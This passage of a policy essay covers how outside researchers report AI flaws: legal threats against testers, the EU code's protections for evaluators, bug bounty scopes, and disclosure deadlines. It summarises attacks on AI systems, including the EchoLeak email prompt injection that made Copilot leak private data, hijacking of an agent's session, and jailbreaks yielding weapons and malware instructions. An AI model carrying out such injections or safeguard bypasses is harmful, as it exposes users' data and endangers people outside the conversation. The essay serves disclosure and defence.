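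Commissioned testers are in a much weaker position because they have usually promised secrecy. But the 2016 law protects people who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A tester could rely on this to report suspected fraud to a regulator, but not to publish a finding or to report a danger that involves no suspected violation.

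### When companies tried to stop publication

Legal threats have stopped researchers from publishing even when no court had ruled publication unlawful. In September 2000 the Secure Digital Music Initiative, a music and technology industry group, invited the public to break its methods for marking digital music. A team led by Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten defeated most of them but refused the prize money because accepting it would have required secrecy.

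In April 2001 an executive of the Recording Industry Association of America warned the team by letter that publishing could expose it to legal action under the copyright law that contains section 1201. The researchers withdrew their paper from a conference that month. They then sued for a ruling that they could publish, and the association denied that it had ever meant to sue. The team presented the paper in August, about four months after withdrawing it. In November a judge dismissed the case because no live dispute remained, so the researchers never got a ruling on whether section 1201 covered their paper.

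Michael Lynn faced a stronger claim. He worked for the security firm Internet Security Systems and had found a way to run his own code on Cisco's routers, which he planned to explain at the Black Hat conference in July 2005. His employer agreed with Cisco to cancel the talk, and Cisco had his slides torn out of the printed conference books. Lynn resigned and gave the talk anyway. Both companies went to court the same day, and their claims included copyright infringement and misuse of trade secrets. He settled a day later, agreeing to a permanent order not to discuss the material further.

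Lynn's position resembled that of a commissioned tester, because he had studied Cisco's code as part of his job and his employer had agreed with Cisco to withhold the work. Felten's team had refused the prize to avoid promising secrecy. People who sign a non-disclosure agreement to join the private jailbreak bounties give up the freedom that Felten's team kept.

In 2008, Boston's transit authority sued three Massachusetts Institute of Technology students under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act because they planned to present flaws in its fare cards at a conference. One judge temporarily blocked the talk, and the order was still in force when the conference ended, so the students could not give it there. Another judge then refused to extend the order, finding that the act probably did not cover speaking to an audience.

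Bans on publication are easier to challenge when they appear in standard contracts. Network Associates, which made McAfee antivirus software, told customers that they could not publish reviews or benchmark results without its consent. After the company complained about an unfavourable review of its firewall in a trade magazine, New York's attorney general sued. In January 2003 a state judge ordered Network Associates to stop using the clause, on the fairly narrow ground that the company had presented the ban among the "rules and regulations" for the software. That wording could mislead customers into thinking that the law itself forbade reviews, so a ban without it might have survived.

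The Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 voids terms in standard consumer contracts that forbid or penalise honest reviews, "performance assessments" and similar analyses. It also voids terms that make customers give up their intellectual-property rights in a review, although a company may require a non-exclusive licence to use it. SpaceXSI's claim to own all feedback could conflict with this rule if the feedback counts as a review.

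The Act gives AI researchers limited protection. It covers individuals who accept a contract they had no real chance to negotiate, so a university with a business agreement may fall outside it. Employees and contractors testing for the company are also excluded. Whether the Act applies to free accounts is less certain, because it refers to contracts used in selling or leasing goods and services. Companies can still protect trade secrets. The Act protects the review but not the way the reviewer collected the evidence, so a developer could let a researcher publish a jailbreak rate and still sue over the jailbreaking.

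*X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate* was a suit of this kind. The center, a non-profit, had published reports about hate speech on X, formerly Twitter. X sued in July 2023, alleging that the center had scraped posts in breach of X's terms and used someone else's login to reach data held by a monitoring company. X did not claim that the reports were defamatory. It sought tens of millions of dollars for advertising it said it had lost.

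In March 2024 Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case and wrote that it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech". He struck out X's state-law claims, including breach of contract, under a California law that lets courts quickly reject suits aimed at public debate. X could not use a contract claim to recover money it lost because advertisers read the reports. Its CFAA claim failed because X had not shown the kind of technical harm that statute requires. X appealed to the Ninth Circuit.

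The decision is encouraging for AI researchers, because a developer that sued mainly over bad publicity would face the same objections. But it does not make scraping lawful, and researchers may have less protection in states without a similar law. A developer could ask only for its investigation costs and an order to stop, which would be harder to describe as punishment for speech. Even a defendant who wins has to find lawyers, which the center could do more easily than an artist with one account.

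### What Europe promises evaluators

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, includes a promise that deals directly with retaliation. Developers can sign the code voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk". Developers that sign this chapter agree to give an adequate number of independent outside evaluators free access to these models after release. The access should include the versions with the fewest safeguards and the models' written reasoning, where these exist. A developer doesn't have to provide this access for a model that is as safe as one already assessed.

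The signatories also promise not to take "any legal or technical retaliation" against these evaluators for testing a model or publishing the findings. "Technical" is an important word here, because it should cover closing an account as well as filing a lawsuit. The promise holds as long as the evaluators:

- do not intentionally disrupt the model's availability without permission
- do not intentionally access or use confidential user data in breach of EU law, and limit, protect and delete any that they do obtain
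- do not intentionally use their access for activities that pose a significant risk to public safety
- do not use their findings to threaten the developer, its users or others
- follow the developer's published disclosure procedure

That procedure must not let the developer delay publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for example because publication would greatly increase the danger. This limit is about six weeks, close to CERT/CC's 45-day default. The published excerpts of OpenAI's supplier contract set no deadline.

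Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among the first to sign the code in August 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains this promise. Meta refused to sign.

The main weakness is that developers choose who gets this access, using criteria they publish. The promise refers to those evaluators, so it probably does not protect someone who tests through an ordinary account without being selected. It is also in a chapter of the code about large-scale dangers such as weapons, cyber attacks and loss of human control, so a psychologist studying how a chatbot treats distressed people might not qualify. The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models since August 2026, but the code does not give a mistreated evaluator a clear right to sue.

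Another European rule, the EU's software directive, is more useful for software that people can download. Someone with the right to use a copy of a program may observe, study and test how it works while running it normally, and a contract cannot take this right away. Users of a hosted model generally do not have a copy, and it is unsettled whether a model's weights count as a program.

Protection from criminal charges depends on national law. Portugal changed its cybercrime law in December 2025 so that some security research is no longer punishable, even without the system owner's permission. To qualify, researchers must aim only to find existing vulnerabilities and improve security, do no more than necessary and seek no profit beyond normal professional pay. The law rules out phishing, malware and attacks that overload a service. Researchers must promptly report what they find to the system's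 owner and the national cybersecurity authority, and delete any data they obtained no later than ten days after the vulnerability is fixed.

This is stronger than the US Justice Department's policy because it is part of the criminal law, so courts have to apply it and prosecutors cannot withdraw it. But like the US policy, it protects only the search for security vulnerabilities. A study of biased answers would still depend on the argument that asking a chatbot questions as an ordinary user is not illegal access to a computer.

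### Closing the account

A developer can stop a study without winning any of these cases, by cutting off the researchers' access. In August 2021, without going to trial, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising on its platform. Volunteers had installed a browser extension that sent the researchers copies of the advertisements they saw. Facebook called this unauthorised scraping and said that an agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission required it to protect users' privacy. A senior Commission official publicly replied that the agreement did not require Facebook to disable the accounts.

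Under US law, a company can generally choose its customers, within limits such as anti-discrimination law. *Van Buren* and *Sandvig* limit when breaking the terms is a crime, and the Consumer Review Fairness Act can void a ban on reviews, but none of them requires a developer to keep serving someone whose tests it dislikes. A researcher could sue if the developer had broken its own contract, but that would be difficult under terms as broad as Midjourney's.

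Proving retaliation would also be difficult, because a researcher who has used jailbreaks has usually broken one of the developer's rules. The developer can cite that breach whatever its real motive for suspending the researcher. To win, the researcher would need a binding promise that good-faith testing is not grounds for suspension, and under the EU code developers make that promise only to evaluators they have accepted.

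## Can AI flaws be reported and fixed like software bugs?

A researcher who keeps access to a system and finds a flaw still needs someone to accept the report and act on it. Software security has a process for this, which AI developers have largely copied. The process suits bugs like the one in React, where a crafted request reliably exploited a vulnerable server and one patch removed the cause. Some AI flaws are very similar, but others occur only some of the time, have no single cause to patch, or harm people without any attacker.

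### A data leak with a CVE number

In January 2025 the security firm Aim Security told Microsoft about a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's emails and documents. Aim later named the flaw EchoLeak. An outsider could exploit it by sending an employee an email that led Copilot to leak private material, even if the employee never clicked on anything.

The report went through the usual stages. Microsoft confirmed the flaw and repaired it on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. On 11 June it published the flaw as CVE-2025-32711, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, and Aim published its account. Microsoft reported that no customers had been affected. The process took about five months, compared with four days for the React bug, but it had no deployment stage, which was the weakest part of the React case.

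Microsoft assigns CVE numbers to flaws in its own products. In 2024 it began publishing them for critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers did not need to act. Other companies that run AI services can fix a flaw without creating a public record.

The idea of numbering AI flaws predates EchoLeak. *On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems* (2021), from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which runs CERT/CC, asked what would happen if machine learning flaws received CVE numbers. In their 2026 FLARE-AI study, Longpre and colleagues counted only two CVEs related to machine learning. EchoLeak also has a CVE number, so their count presumably excludes flaws in products built around a model.

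A similar case involved ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can act on a user's behalf. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the US government's testers at CAISI found two flaws that could, under certain conditions, let an attacker control a user's session remotely and impersonate the user. CAISI's attack combined ordinary security flaws with a hijacking of the agent, and it worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, so an attack that involves a model can be fixed quickly, like an ordinary software bug.

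### A bypass shared by several developers

In April 2025 CERT/CC published a vulnerability note about two jailbreaks that worked on assistants from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and other developers. The jailbreaks could make the assistants give instructions on subjects such as weapons and malware. Outside researchers had reported the flaws to CERT/CC, which can contact many companies about the same flaw.

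The early stages resembled those for EchoLeak, except that each developer had to check its own services. Remediation was different. CERT/CC reported that various developers had changed their services to prevent the jailbreaks, but there was no patched version for outsiders to look for. Even if a researcher repeated the original prompts and they failed, reworded versions might still work.

The number of companies involved was not the main difficulty. In January 2024 CERT/CC coordinated the disclosure of LeftoverLocals, a flaw in graphics processors that could let one program read data left behind by another, including parts of a chatbot's answers. The flaw affected chips from several makers, but it had a definite cause, the failure to clear a region of memory, and each maker could work on removing it.

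### Five points of comparison

The table compares the React bug with EchoLeak, the shared jailbreaks and the example of an assistant that gives bad advice to people in a mental-health crisis.

| Question | React bug | EchoLeak | Shared jailbreaks | Bad mental-health advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it reproduce? | Yes, on vulnerable versions | Yes, well enough for Microsoft to confirm it | At a rate that can vary with the model and wording | At a rate that testers have to measure |
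| Is there a discrete fix? | One patch | Changes to Microsoft's service | For known wordings, but not for every variant | Often not; the model may need retraining |
| How severe is it? | 10.0 | 9.3 | Low for each jailbreak, but the number of services adds to the risk | No common scale |
| How many developers share it? | One library, used in many products | One | Several | Possibly many |
| Does it need an attacker? | Yes | Yes | Yes, usually the user | No |

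A flaw that appears only sometimes is harder for the developer to confirm. The user of a hosted service often cannot see which version of the model answered, and an unannounced update can make the flaw impossible to reproduce. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, how the user accessed it and the user's location. Most reporting systems ask only for the model's name or leave the other details to an open text box.

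OpenAI deals with this problem by setting a threshold. Its public Safety Bug Bounty, which opened in March 2026, covers attacks in which someone else's text hijacks a user's agent, but only if the behaviour is "reproducible at least 50% of the time". The announcement does not set a number of attempts, which matters for borderline cases. If staff try an attack ten times and require five successes, an attack with a true success rate of 40% will pass about 37% of the time, and one with a true rate of exactly 50% will fail about 38% of the time. If they try it 100 times and require 50 successes, the 40% attack will pass only about 3% of the time.

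The threshold also leaves out flaws that would be serious at scale. If a hidden instruction hijacks an agent in only 1% of attempts, an attacker who sends it to 500 people has a better than 99% chance of hijacking at least one agent, assuming the attempts are independent. A threshold saves staff from investigating chance failures, but they could judge the danger better from a rate measured over a minimum number of attempts.

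The most disputed point is whether these flaws can be fixed. When OpenAI opened its security bounty in 2023, it excluded model safety issues because "they are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", as quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, argue that companies can usually implement a fix once they learn about a jailbreak. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests safeguards for developers, so he knows the work well and stands to gain from more of it.

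Both sides can be right because they may mean different things by a fix. A developer can stop a particular jailbreak without removing the weakness that made it possible. UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025) reports that UK AISI found a way to bypass the safeguards of every system it tested. The institute also reported that the time its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse rose from about 10 minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. This suggests that progress on safeguards is more a matter of making attacks harder than of reducing the number of open bugs.

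The standard severity scale for software flaws also suits some AI flaws poorly, because it measures harm to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data and systems. EchoLeak scored highly because it exposed confidential data. A jailbreak that produces weapons instructions may leave every account and server intact, and the scale does not measure its main danger, which is to people outside the conversation. Academic researchers whom Longpre and colleagues consulted wanted separate ratings for harm to individuals and to society. An assistant that flatters its users may do little harm to each person but a lot across millions.

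Laboratory demonstrations can also exaggerate how serious a flaw is. CSET's *Securing AI*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that published attacks on machine learning tend to ignore practical obstacles, such as getting access to the system or changes in lighting. For example, a sticker that fools an image classifier in a laboratory may not fool a car's cameras on a wet road.

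Flaws shared by several models are common enough to need their own process. After a large public contest in attacking AI agents, Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) reported in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* that successful attacks often worked on other models too. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, describes universal jailbreaks in leading models as "coordination problems, not single-vendor bugs".

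Much of the harm that AI systems cause involves no attacker, so it falls outside the work of security teams. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) compared developers' reporting policies with 320 recorded AI incidents. The policies and academic research focused on technical vulnerabilities, but most of the incidents concerned unsafe content. The incident database draws on submissions from journalists, users and researchers, so it may over-represent failures that are easy to see. Still, the mismatch suggests that a process limited to attacks would miss many of the problems that affect ordinary users.

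### What public bounties accept

Developers' public programmes largely follow this division between attacks on other people and unwanted answers.

| Programme | Main flaws accepted | Main exclusions | Highest advertised reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Security Bug Bounty | Security vulnerabilities, including access beyond a user's permissions | Model safety issues, under the 2023 rules | $172,000 with bonuses |
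| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Hijacked agents, harmful actions by agents, leaks of proprietary information, evasion of account controls | Jailbreaks and content-policy bypasses without demonstrable safety or abuse impact | $7,500 |
| Google's AI programme | Three of the four kinds of prompt attack that Google defines, and other security flaws | Content violations, which go to other channels | $30,000 with bonuses, at its launch in 2025 |
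| Anthropic's programmes on HackerOne | Vulnerabilities through a public form; universal jailbreaks through a separate programme with an application | The public form covers vulnerabilities rather than every flaw | $35,000 in the jailbreak programme |

OpenAI's security bounty is more established than its safety bounty. It rewarded 409 vulnerabilities between April 2023 and March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine. In November 2026 OpenAI raised the security bounty's rewards, and the midpoints of the ranges for medium, high and critical findings more than quadrupled on average. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports base rewards of up to $100,000 for exceptional critical findings and extra money for high-quality reports. Quinn reported that the safety bounty's top reward was $7,500 when it opened.

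OpenAI's higher payouts for security bugs would give a researcher who could work on either security or safety a strong financial reason to choose security. The difference does not necessarily mean that OpenAI considers safety flaws less important, since a company may also pay more for bugs that are harder to find.

OpenAI's staff can move a report between the two programmes, so the researcher does not have to guess which one is right. OpenAI may reward a flaw outside the listed categories if it gives a direct path to user harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The assistant's bad mental-health advice could lead directly to harm but have no such steps to fix it. The standard for what counts as a bug has therefore changed less since 2023 than the name "Safety Bug Bounty" suggests.

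Piao and colleagues found the same pattern across the industry. They examined 264 companies that build products with substantial AI capabilities. About 36% had no public channel for reporting flaws, and only 18% mentioned AI issues in their policies. Among the policies that did, the treatment depended heavily on the type of flaw:

| Type of flaw | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
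|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a model through its answers) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements presented as fact) | 1 | 6 |

These are small counts of explicit mentions, so the 27% acceptance rate for jailbreaks could change noticeably if two or three companies rewrote their policies. The policies are also changing quickly. Piao and colleagues recorded AI-related updates at seven companies in 2023 and at least twenty in 2024.

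### The reasons for leaving jailbreaks out

The most common reason companies in the survey gave for exclusions was a lack of demonstrable impact, which eight mentioned. Seven regarded the behaviour as expected, five cited problems reproducing the flaw, four considered the risk low and two said they could not patch it. Google said that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session" and that fully preventing jailbreaks may be infeasible.

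Google's point about the user's own session holds for the examples OpenAI excludes, such as rude language or information anyone can find with a search engine. A bounty that paid for those would attract thousands of reports of little value. But the point doesn't hold for a jailbreak that gives useful help with a weapon, because the victims are outside the session. OpenAI and Anthropic accept this in practice by paying for such jailbreaks through their restricted programmes.

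Whether a flaw can be patched is also an imperfect test of which reports to accept, because nobody can reliably tell if a discrete fix exists until someone has investigated. If Anthropic had refused all jailbreak reports as unfixable, it might have missed the programming error that its first private bounty uncovered.

Commercial interest may also affect what companies put in scope. Model extraction is nearly always included, and Piao and colleagues think this is probably because it threatens the company's intellectual property. OpenAI's safety bounty also pays for answers that reveal proprietary information about its models' reasoning. Companies have legitimate reasons to cover these flaws, but doing so mostly protects them rather than their users.

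Public forms exist for reporting flaws, but a researcher who finds a serious jailbreak may have to join a private programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement to report it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that researchers who find dangerous flaws have nowhere safe to report them, which is too strong for flaws in general but fairer for serious jailbreaks. Even with restrictions on its private programme, a developer could accept an unsolicited report privately from anyone and decide later whether to pay for it.

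A developer that won't pay for reports of a flaw may still accept them. OpenAI has a separate form for reporting harmful content, and Google also sends such reports elsewhere. But among the four developer channels in the FLARE-AI study, OpenAI's content form was the only one with neither a process for sharing reports nor a route to public disclosure. Someone who reports bad medical advice through it therefore gets much less of the process used for software bugs than someone who reports a data leak.

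### The UK proposal for safeguard bypasses

In 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute (AISI) tried to adapt the process for reporting software bugs to jailbreaks. AISI's *From bugs to bypasses* introduces the work, and Professional Security reports that the two bodies suggested principles for "Safeguard Bypass Bounty Programmes" and "Safeguard Bypass Disclosure Programmes". The names follow the software distinction between programmes that pay for reports and programmes that only accept them.

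Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* describes the hope that such programmes will keep safeguards effective after release, as vulnerability disclosure helps to do for ordinary software. The principles draw partly on UK AISI's experience judging the Gray Swan Agent Red-Teaming Challenge, which Zou, Lin and colleagues analysed. Participants made 1.8 million attempts to attack 22 AI agents, of which more than 60,000 succeeded.

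The contest shows that outsiders will find bypasses if a programme invites them to look. It also shows a limit of treating AI flaws like software bugs. A company can assign each of 50 security bugs to an engineer, but it cannot investigate 60,000 successful prompts one at a time. Staff would have to group the prompts by technique and treat each group as one flaw to fix. Two companies that grouped the same prompts differently would report different numbers of flaws.

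### What CERT/CC learned from AI cases

In *Lessons Learned in Coordinated Disclosure for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Systems* (2024), Householder and colleagues at CERT/CC reviewed the centre's experience. CERT/CC holds that AI systems are software and that existing disclosure practice is the right starting point. Its cases support this for the parts of an AI system that are conventional code. In April 2024, for instance, it published a note about Keras, a library for building models, because loading a model file from an untrusted source could run an attacker's code. A developer can treat such a file like any other malicious file.

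Other problems come from the way AI products are assembled. An assistant may combine one company's model with another's app and a third company's data tools, so the person who finds a flaw may not know whose component caused it. CERT/CC first listed its disclosure challenges for internet-connected devices, which are assembled in a similar way, and later recognised that many of these challenges also affect AI. Security specialists have therefore already worked on the problem of finding the right supplier.

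CERT/CC has an interest in this conclusion because it would handle many of the reports. Its evidence is also stronger for code and shared components than for harmful answers. The April 2025 jailbreak note shows that CERT/CC can tell several developers about a bypass, but not that it can get them to remove the underlying weakness.

### The DEF CON bounty on OLMo

An experiment at the DEF CON hacker conference in August 2024 went further by changing what counted as a flaw. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) had argued in *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* that flaws in machine learning differ enough from software vulnerabilities to need their own disclosure process. Under their proposal, the developer documents what a model is for and how it should behave, and an outsider reports a flaw by showing that the model does not match that documentation.

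Defining a flaw as a departure from what the developer has documented helps with problems that involve no attacker. Suppose a developer states in a model card, the document that describes a model, that the model refuses requests for medical doses. A tester who shows that it answers 30% of them has found a flaw, even if nobody has misused it. But a developer can avoid flaws under this definition by promising very little.

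The event, the second Generative Red Team, tested OLMo, an openly released language model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. Participants received model cards that set out the model's intent and scope, and they had to submit statistically valid evidence rather than one bad answer. An independent panel was available to settle disputes, according to Longpre and colleagues. *To Err is AI* (McGregor and colleagues, 2024) reports that 495 hackers took part and that a panel from OLMo's safety programme paid those who showed that the model's documentation needed to change.

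The event showed that a developer can accept reports about a model's general behaviour, check them and pay for them. The usual remedy, though, was to correct the documentation. Like a software advisory, this tells users more accurately what the model does, but it doesn't make the model safer.

Flaws in OLMo were unusually easy to reproduce, since anyone could download a copy that would not change. A hosted assistant can change between the report and the check. Its developer would also have more to lose from a public correction than a non-profit that had invited hackers to find mistakes. AI Village's *Coordinated Flaws Enumeration*, written by one of the organisers before the event, acknowledged that the proposed process was mostly untested. One conference is a useful first test, but it cannot show how the process would work for a commercial product over several years.

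### FLARE-AI: one report for many recipients

The most developed attempt to connect these channels is FLARE-AI, an open-source system that turns a single form into reports for several organisations. Longpre and colleagues first compared 12 existing systems from AI developers, security agencies and databases of AI incidents. Between June and August 2025 they also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including nine people at AI developers and 14 academic researchers. Some security researchers tested early versions of the form using flaws they had already found.

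The three systems that allow anonymous reports belong to Anthropic, CERT/CC and the AI Incident Database. Eight of the 12 systems have some process for sharing reports with other organisations, but the study found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors. The forms vary in length. OpenAI's security form has seven fields, four of them compulsory, while one from the research organisation MITRE has 53, 15 of them compulsory. A short form encourages people to report, but may not give the developer enough detail to reproduce the flaw.

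Longpre and colleagues identified five recurring problems:

- Researchers often do not know which reporting systems exist or what will happen to a report.
- Systems differ in the flaws they accept and the categories they use.
- Forms ask for different information and often omit details that developers need.
- Recipients rarely pass reports on, so the researcher has to contact each company separately.
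- Few systems give guidance on child sexual abuse material, which it can be illegal to possess or submit even as evidence.

FLARE-AI handles the last problem by first asking whether the flaw involves such material. If it does, the system stops the normal report and directs the person reporting to specialist authorities. It also asks whether harm has already occurred and whether someone with bad intentions could use the flaw. The answers determine which of four types of report it produces. A leak that an attacker has already used is reported as a security incident, and one that nobody has used is reported as a vulnerability. Harm without an attacker is reported as a real-world incident, and a risk of such harm is reported as a hazard.

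The rest of the form then changes to suit the type of report. Someone who reports bad mental-health advice, for example, would see questions about the harm but not about an attacker's methods. Only six fields are compulsory, but people who can supply more detail can fill in up to 30. The finished report is machine-readable, and the researcher can keep it or choose recipients from a suggested list, including developers, government agencies and incident databases.

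One possible recipient of flaw reports is CERT/CC. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, CERT/CC staff review reports from FLARE-AI and can arrange disclosure with all the affected companies and issue CVE numbers and vulnerability notes. A researcher with a jailbreak that works on five assistants could therefore fill in one form instead of five.

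FLARE-AI makes flaw reports easier to deliver, and it probably does this well because several recipients helped design it. It does not oblige any company to accept a report or act on it. If OpenAI's bounty excludes a jailbreak, OpenAI can still reject a report of it sent through FLARE-AI. Easier delivery could also make sorting harder by sending weak or duplicate reports to many companies at once. Security researchers raised this concern during the consultation and suggested software that recognises similar reports.

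Longpre and colleagues also did not measure whether FLARE-AI increases the number of useful reports or speeds up fixes, leaving those questions to future research. Several of them work for organisations that receive reports, including Google, Hugging Face and CERT/CC, so outside researchers would be better placed to evaluate the results.

### What evidence would show that the model transfers

The best test would be whether repairs last. For each accepted report, a developer could measure how often the flaw appears before and after the fix, using both the original prompts and new ones written by a separate team. Suppose a jailbreak's success rate falls from 60% to zero with the original prompts but only from 55% to 50% with the new ones. The developer has then blocked the original prompts but barely reduced the underlying flaw. If both rates fall close to zero and stay there in the next version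 of the model, the repair resembles a software patch.

Developers could test whether severity ratings are consistent without revealing anything to the public. Staff at several companies would separately rate the same 50 reports, including data leaks, jailbreaks and harmful advice. If they largely agreed about the leaks but not the rest, the software process would need a different severity scale for the other flaws. If they disagreed about everything, that would suggest a more general problem with the rating method.

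FLARE-AI also makes it possible to test whether sharing reports among developers speeds up repairs. When a harmless but real flaw affected several developers, a coordinator could choose at random which of them to notify immediately and which to notify a week later. If the flaw's rate fell much faster in the first group, that would show that sharing reports helps. If the rates fell equally slowly in both groups, the repair itself would be causing the delay, and a better reporting system would help little.

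## When should a finding be published, and how much of the method?

People who find software flaws usually give the vendor a set time to fix them, often 45 or 90 days, and then publish. In November 2026 Google and Anthropic both announced shorter periods for the flaws they find in other people's software, because AI models now help attackers find the same flaws sooner. Developers are less willing to accept a deadline when the flaw is in their own product.

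### The deadlines finders set

Project Zero is a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software. From 2021 it gave vendors up to 90 days to fix a flaw and, if they did, waited another 30 days so that users could install the fix. According to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026), the team has dropped the extra 30 days and now publishes the technical details 90 days after its report, even if no fix exists. This 90-day period will fall to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028.

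Project Zero believes that secrecy protects users for less time than it used to, because language models help attackers discover flaws during the embargo and work out from a patch which flaw it fixes. The team now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, so it can no longer negotiate with vendors over whether each one counts as fixed.

Vendors warned that suddenly cutting Google Project Zero's disclosure deadline to 30 days would expose unfixed flaws to attackers. They also expected to neglect more severe flaws that others had reported without a deadline. Project Zero responded by phasing the cut in. Security researcher Marcus Hutchins predicted in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* that software maintainers would "burn out and give up". Ivan Milenkovic of the security firm Qualys considered the vendors' objection fair, but said in Infosecurity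 Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028* that the alternative was to let attackers set the deadline.

Anthropic uses its Claude models to look for flaws in open-source software and, with permission, in closed-source software. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Anthropic aims to share details of critical and high-severity flaws after 30 days and of other flaws after 45 days, or once a patch is out if that is sooner. These periods apply to flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, and earlier reports have a 90-day deadline. It generally waits 30 days after a patch before publishing the full technical details.

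OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets no fixed timetable for publishing flaws that OpenAI finds in others' software. OpenAI usually publishes only with the vendor's consent, but it may publish without consent if, for example, attackers are already using the flaw or the vendor has not acted diligently.

Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, from August 2026, is more useful for AI because it separates two kinds of flaw. A security vulnerability is reproducible, widely agreed to be undesirable, useful to attackers and possible to fix. Transluce counts universal jailbreaks as security vulnerabilities, and will generally publish such findings within 60 days of telling the developer. It calls most other problems "behavioral flaws", including flattery, manipulation and bad handling of mental-health conversations. It decides case by case whether to give advance notice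 of these, considering whether a fix is feasible and likely, and whether secrecy would help the public.

| Finder and product | When details become public | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Project Zero, others' software | 90 days after the report, falling to 60 and then 30 | Active attacks; details already public; a vendor's request to publish |
| Anthropic, others' software | 90 days; from January 2027, 30 for severe flaws and 45 for others | 14 more days for a vendor making progress; a 7-day target during active attacks |
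| OpenAI, others' software | No fixed date; usually after the vendor consents | Active attacks; an unresponsive vendor; a legal duty |
| Transluce, security flaws in public AI systems | Generally within 60 days of notice | Hazardous detail; test integrity; retaliating developers; binding agreements |
| Transluce, behavioural flaws | Case by case | The same |
| Outsiders, Anthropic's systems | After written notice from Anthropic | None stated |

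Anthropic and Project Zero disagree about whether severe flaws need shorter deadlines. Project Zero argues that severity changes how much a flaw hurts users but not how likely attackers are to find it. If a flaw does twice as much harm both before and after publication, the best publication date stays the same. Anthropic's shorter deadlines for severe flaws make sense if vendors can fix those flaws faster by giving them priority.

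### Whether developers accept the same terms

In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Anthropic supports outsiders' right to publish flaws they find in its systems, but asks them not to reveal even that a flaw exists until the company gives them written notice. It promises to acknowledge a report within three business days but sets no date after which the finder may publish without its agreement. The bug bounty terms it posts on HackerOne contain the same condition.

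Suppose Anthropic reports a severe flaw to an open-source project on 1 January 2027, and on the same day an outsider reports an equally severe flaw to Anthropic. Anthropic could publish on 31 January. The outsider would still need notice from Anthropic before publishing, and if they published without it, they could lose the company's promise not to sue.

Any vendor, including Anthropic, could object that early publication would expose its customers. But Anthropic can fix a hosted service for all users at once, while most open-source maintainers have to wait for users to install the fix. Anthropic may well let outsiders publish quickly in practice. If so, it would lose little by promising them the same 30 and 45 days, with the same 14-day extension.

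The policy does not cover adversarial testing of Anthropic's models or problems with their answers, which people can report by email. Its request for secrecy therefore does not apply to those reports, but neither does its safe harbour.

Google's Project Zero applies its standard 90-day deadline to Google's own products too. Of the 376 flaws it reported under that deadline between 2019 and 2021, 60 were in Google's products, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Google asks other finders for reasonable advance notice before they publish. Under Google's *Expanding Transparency*, the company will automatically publish reports submitted from 1 December 2026 that earn a reward of $10,000 or more, at least 30 days after it fixes the flaw. This rule helps researchers learn from past reports, but it puts no pressure on Google to fix flaws, because the 30 days start only after the fix.

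OpenAI's approach to reporting flaws in other companies' software is milder than Anthropic's, so it has less of a double standard. But OpenAI reserves the right to publish if a vendor does nothing, while participants in its biology bounties sign a non-disclosure agreement that covers all their findings. A working biology jailbreak is more dangerous than most software bugs, though.

All three companies have accepted one deadline, the EU code's usual limit of 30 business days, but it covers only evaluators they have chosen.

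### Does publication make vendors patch faster?

The main argument for a deadline is that vendors act faster when a flaw is public or soon will be. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) tested part of this in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, using records from CERT and SecurityFocus, the company that ran Bugtraq. They used a hazard model, which estimates the chance that a vendor will release a patch at a given moment if it has not already.

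Publishing a flaw multiplied the vendor's chance of releasing a patch on a given day by nearly 2.5. For example, a vendor with a constant 0.5% daily chance would take 200 days on average to release a patch. Multiplying that chance by 2.5 would cut the average to 80 days. Vendors also responded faster to severe flaws, and open-source vendors were faster than closed-source ones. A second set of public data gave consistent results.

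This is good evidence that publication matters, but the published flaws were not chosen at random, and they may have differed from the others in ways that also affected how quickly vendors fixed them. The study also measured the effect of publication, while a deadline is supposed to work mostly through the threat of publication.

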